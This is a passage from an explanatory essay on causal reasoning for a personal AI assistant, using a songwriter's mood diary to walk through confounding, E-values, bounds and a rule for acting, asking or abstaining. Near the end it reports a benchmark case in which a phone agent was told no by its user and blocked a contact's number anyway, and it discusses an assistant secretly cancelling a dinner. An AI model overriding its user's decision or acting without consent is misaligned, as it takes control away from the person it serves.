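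Suppose the songwriter finishes six songs in a month spent on a project and two in any other month. Albums take a long time, so 80% of project days follow a project month, compared with 20% of other days. In version A, the average number of songs finished in the month before is then

low days: 0.68 × 6 + 0.32 × 2 = 4.7

other days: 0.32 × 6 + 0.68 × 2 = 3.3

If a user's mood today correlates with their songwriting output last month, the mood can't have caused the output, so something else must connect them. In a real example, *Prenatal maternal stress* reports that mothers' stress had very similar associations with birth and childhood outcomes whether researchers measured it before or after the outcome, which suggests that much of the link was due to confounding.

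This check takes little effort if the songwriter's files have dates, but it can mislead in two ways. If each project lasts only a week, today's project won't have affected last month's songs. Both averages would then be 4, and the assistant would wrongly conclude that there was no confounding. The check would also fail to detect cases where writing well lowers the songwriter's mood the same evening.

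A false alarm is also possible. If low mood did help and the songwriter's low spells lasted for months, a low day would usually follow a low month with many songs. The assistant could guard against this by comparing days that followed months with a similar mood, but 200 days cover fewer than seven months, which leaves very little to compare. Researchers often skip this kind of reasoning. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, of which only 4.3% explained why the control should share the bias of the main comparison.

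### The E-value

If the songwriter doesn't answer, the assistant can still calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to produce the whole pattern. The *E-value* expresses this as a ratio. Good writing is 0.52 / 0.28 = 1.86 times as common on low days as on other days, and the formula gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.86 + √(1.86 × 0.86) ≈ 3.1

A hidden factor could explain away the link if it was 3.1 times as common on low days as on other days and also made good writing 3.1 times as likely. If one of these ratios is smaller, the other has to be larger. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, prove that factors with ratios a and b can account for an observed ratio of at most

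a × b / (a + b − 1)

The album is four times as common on low days (80% against 20%) and makes good writing three times as likely (60% against 20%). With a = 4 and b = 3, the limit is 12 / 6 = 2.00, which is more than 1.86, so a factor like the album could explain the whole link. A factor with both ratios equal to 2 could explain only part of it, because its limit is 1.33.

An E-value is only a threshold for how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain away a correlation. Judging whether any real factor is that strong requires knowledge of the songwriter's life. An E-value of 3.1 can look reassuring beside those for the main estimates in *Associations of suffering with facets of health and well-being among working adults*, which ranged from 1.06 to 2.44. But a fourfold difference is not unusual for one person, because albums, tours and deadlines are either happening or not.

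The diary is also small. If each day counts as independent evidence, the 95% interval for the ratio of 1.86 has a lower limit of about 1.29, which has an E-value of only 1.9. The E-value covers only confounding, so it does not account for bias introduced if the songwriter leaves out unproductive low days or rates sad songs too generously.

In tests by Xiang and colleagues, ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced all 11 published E-values exactly, while DeepSeek V3 was off by up to 0.23. The first three models mostly used the size of the E-value to judge whether confounding could explain a result, and called it unlikely when the value was 4.25. DeepSeek answered "possibly" every time. An assistant that judged the songwriter's 3.1 by its size could confidently reach a completely wrong conclusion. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for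 the reporting of E-values*, accept that people can misuse the measure, but they point to a worse problem, which is that 52 of 69 comparable papers without an E-value apparently didn't discuss unmeasured confounding at all.

### The range of possible effects

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to calculate what the data can establish with no assumptions about hidden factors. The diary shows how 100 low days went, but not how the other 100 would have gone in a low mood. Perhaps none of those would have gone well, or perhaps all of them would. If every day had been low, the number of good days would therefore have been between 52 and 152 out of 200, or 26% to 76%. If no day had been low, it would have been between 28 and 128, or 14% to 64%. The effect of low mood then lies between

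26% − 64% = −38 points

76% − 14% = +62 points

This range includes the true effect in version A, which is zero, but it also includes large harm and large benefit. For any yes-or-no outcome, the range is 100 percentage points wide and includes zero. *Partial Identification*, an interactive tutorial, shows that the range is just as wide with 5,000 cases as with 100.

The calculation needs no new data, and confounding can't make it wrong, but it almost never settles the question. It is useful for showing how much of any narrower answer comes from assumptions. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes a form of sensitivity analysis that builds on such bounds. Suppose the assistant assumes that each unseen rate is between half and double the rate it has observed for the same mood. The other days would then have gone well 26% to 100% of the time in a low mood, and the low days 14%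 to 56% of the time without one. This narrows the effect to between −3 and +55 points. In version A, the assumption holds and the true effect is still zero, even though most of this range favors the sad playlist.

### When a prediction is enough

None of these checks proves that low mood does or doesn't help. An assistant that needed such proof before every suggestion would hardly ever make one, and for many decisions it would be asking for the wrong thing. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare someone deciding whether to perform a rain dance with someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The dancer needs to know whether dancing causes rain. The person with the umbrella only needs to know how likely rain is. With π for the payoff, X for the decision and Y for the outcome, the two parts are

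dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X)

An umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so ∂Y/∂X, the action's effect on the rain, is zero and only the first part matters. The umbrella's value depends on how much it rains, so deciding whether to take one requires predicting the rain. A rain dance is worth nothing in itself, so its value depends entirely on ∂Y/∂X.

Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement, which is painful and worthwhile only if the patient lives long enough to benefit. About 4% of American Medicare patients died between one and twelve months after the operation. Among the 10% of patients a statistical model rated most at risk, 24% did. A doctor can use that prediction without knowing what causes the deaths. They calculate that giving the high-risk patients' operations to lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year, but would also postpone surgery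 for 38,533 people who would have lived.

The songwriter's assistant also faces umbrella problems. Suppose setting up the recording equipment is worthwhile whenever the chance of good writing is above 40%. The equipment doesn't affect the writing, so the assistant only needs to predict whether the writing will be good. If the songwriter mentions a low mood at breakfast and the usual link between low mood and good writing holds, the assistant should suggest setting up the equipment, whether or not the album explains that link. Cancelling dinner to make the songwriter sad is a rain dance, because it can help the writing only if sadness is a cause of good writing.

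Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) argue in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* that even when an action is meant to change the outcome, a good decision requires knowing only whether the effect is large enough to be worthwhile. Suppose a quiet morning raises the chance of good writing by 5 points, and that this is enough to be worthwhile. An assistant that estimates 24 points would still make the right choice, but one that estimates −1 would make the wrong choice despite being much closer to the truth. Confounded data can therefore be good enough for the decision, and may even be better than experimental data if there is far more of it.

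This is a fair point when confounding exaggerates a real benefit. In version B, though, the diary shows a gain of 14 points where the true effect is a loss of 10, so the assistant would get the direction wrong and could not tell from the diary. The businesses that Fernández-Loría and Provost have in mind can also tolerate some wrong decisions, because they routinely run experiments to evaluate how they target customers. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) calls estimating causal effects a "safeguard" that helps decision-makers rule out ineffective treatments. How much an assistant needs that safeguard depends on what happens if it is wrong.

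### A rule for acting, asking and abstaining

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), worked out how software could weigh such mistakes. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming emails and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was higher, and opened the calendar when it was higher still.

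The thresholds depend on what is at stake. Let p be the probability that an action helps, G the gain if it does, L the loss if it doesn't, and k the cost of bothering the user with a question. If the user's answer would settle the matter, asking is worth more than silence when pG is greater than k. Acting without asking is better still only when the expected loss, (1 − p)L, is smaller than k. So the assistant should

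- stay silent if p is below k / G
- ask if p is between k / G and 1 − k / L
- act if p is above 1 − k / L

Suppose an action that helps the songwriter adds 10 points and asking a question subtracts 1. If an unnecessary quiet morning subtracts 2 points, the assistant should ask when p is between 10% and 50%, and can act without asking above that. If an unnecessarily cancelled dinner subtracts 50 points, the assistant would have to be 98% sure before acting without asking. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) adapts a similar rule to voice assistants, with a threshold for acting that rises with the harm a mistake would do.

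The probability p is the chance that the proposed action would improve the writing. The assistant has to estimate it from the checks above and from research on other people, because the diary's 52% is how often the writing went well on low days. For the theory that sadness helps, the checks and the research both suggest that p is low.

Asking the user also helps only if the user knows the answer. The songwriter knows whether an album is under way and whether Thursday's dinner matters, but may not know whether sadness improves the songs. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (2026) proposes that an assistant's response should depend on the source of its uncertainty, and that its options should include waiting and choosing something reversible. Either is better than asking when the user is as uncertain as the assistant.

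The thresholds alone have a serious flaw, because they would let an assistant that was 99% sure cancel the dinner in secret. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by ruling out any action the user hasn't permitted, however large its expected benefit. The proposed system records what the user has authorised, for what purpose and until when. Only verified consent or its withdrawal can change the record, so the assistant can't infer permission because the songwriter didn't complain last time.

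Together, these ideas give a two-step rule. The assistant first checks whether the user would know about the action and has agreed to actions of that kind. If not, it asks or abstains, however good the evidence. It then sets the standard of evidence by how much harm a mistake would do and how easily the user could undo it. If a mistake would do little harm and the songwriter could undo it the same day, a pattern in the records is enough. If a mistake would do more harm but could still be undone, the assistant should first go through the rival explanations with the songwriter. If the harm could be serious or lasting, the assistant should not act without evidence from an experiment.

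### Three actions under the rule

| | Report the pattern | Suggest a quiet morning | Secretly cancel the dinner |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Harm if wrong | Small, unless the songwriter acts on it | A missed call or two | A lonely evening and offended friends |
| Can the songwriter undo it? | Mostly | Yes, at once | No |
| Does the songwriter know? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Decision | Report it with its likely explanation | Suggest it once and accept a no | Abstain |

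Reporting the pattern can do harm, because a songwriter who believes that suffering helps their work may hear "you write better when you're unhappy" as advice. The assistant should ask about the album before it reports anything. It could then say that the writing went well on 60% of days during the album and 20% of other days, regardless of mood. That is more useful than the original pattern and gives the songwriter no reason to stay miserable. If the songwriter asks for the mood figures directly, the assistant should give them and explain why they don't show that mood affects the writing.

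**Suggesting a quiet morning** requires much less evidence than the theory about sadness, because it doesn't depend on changing the songwriter's mood and the songwriter can turn the phone back on at any time. If the songwriter says yes every day, the assistant could offer to turn the phone off automatically. But agreement shows only that the songwriter likes the suggestion. Tang and colleagues warn against treating acceptance as proof of benefit, since a system can get a high acceptance rate through persuasive defaults. The kind of trial described in the previous section could test whether the silence works if the songwriter later wants to know.

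**Secretly cancelling the dinner** fails at the first step, so the assistant doesn't need to settle what causes the good writing. It also fails the second step, because it affects other people and a later apology won't bring the evening back. Asking openly, for example "Do you want to keep Thursday free for the album?", proposes a different action, because it offers the songwriter time instead of sadness and lets them say no.

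Current agents don't reliably respect such an answer. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test of phone agents, describes an agent that saw a text from someone giving a new phone number and asked the user whether it should do anything. The user said no, but the agent labelled the sender as spam and blocked the number. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to put the permission check in separate software that can stop the agent from sending the cancellation, rather than rely on an instruction in the agent's prompt.

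The rule also has to account for the harm of doing nothing. Suppose the diary shows three weeks of low mood, and the songwriter has stopped sleeping and answering friends. Whether any of this helps the songs no longer matters much. Asking how the songwriter is doing would do almost no harm, while staying silent could do a great deal. The assistant should therefore ask, even if the chance that the songwriter needs help is small, and should leave Thursday's dinner in the calendar.
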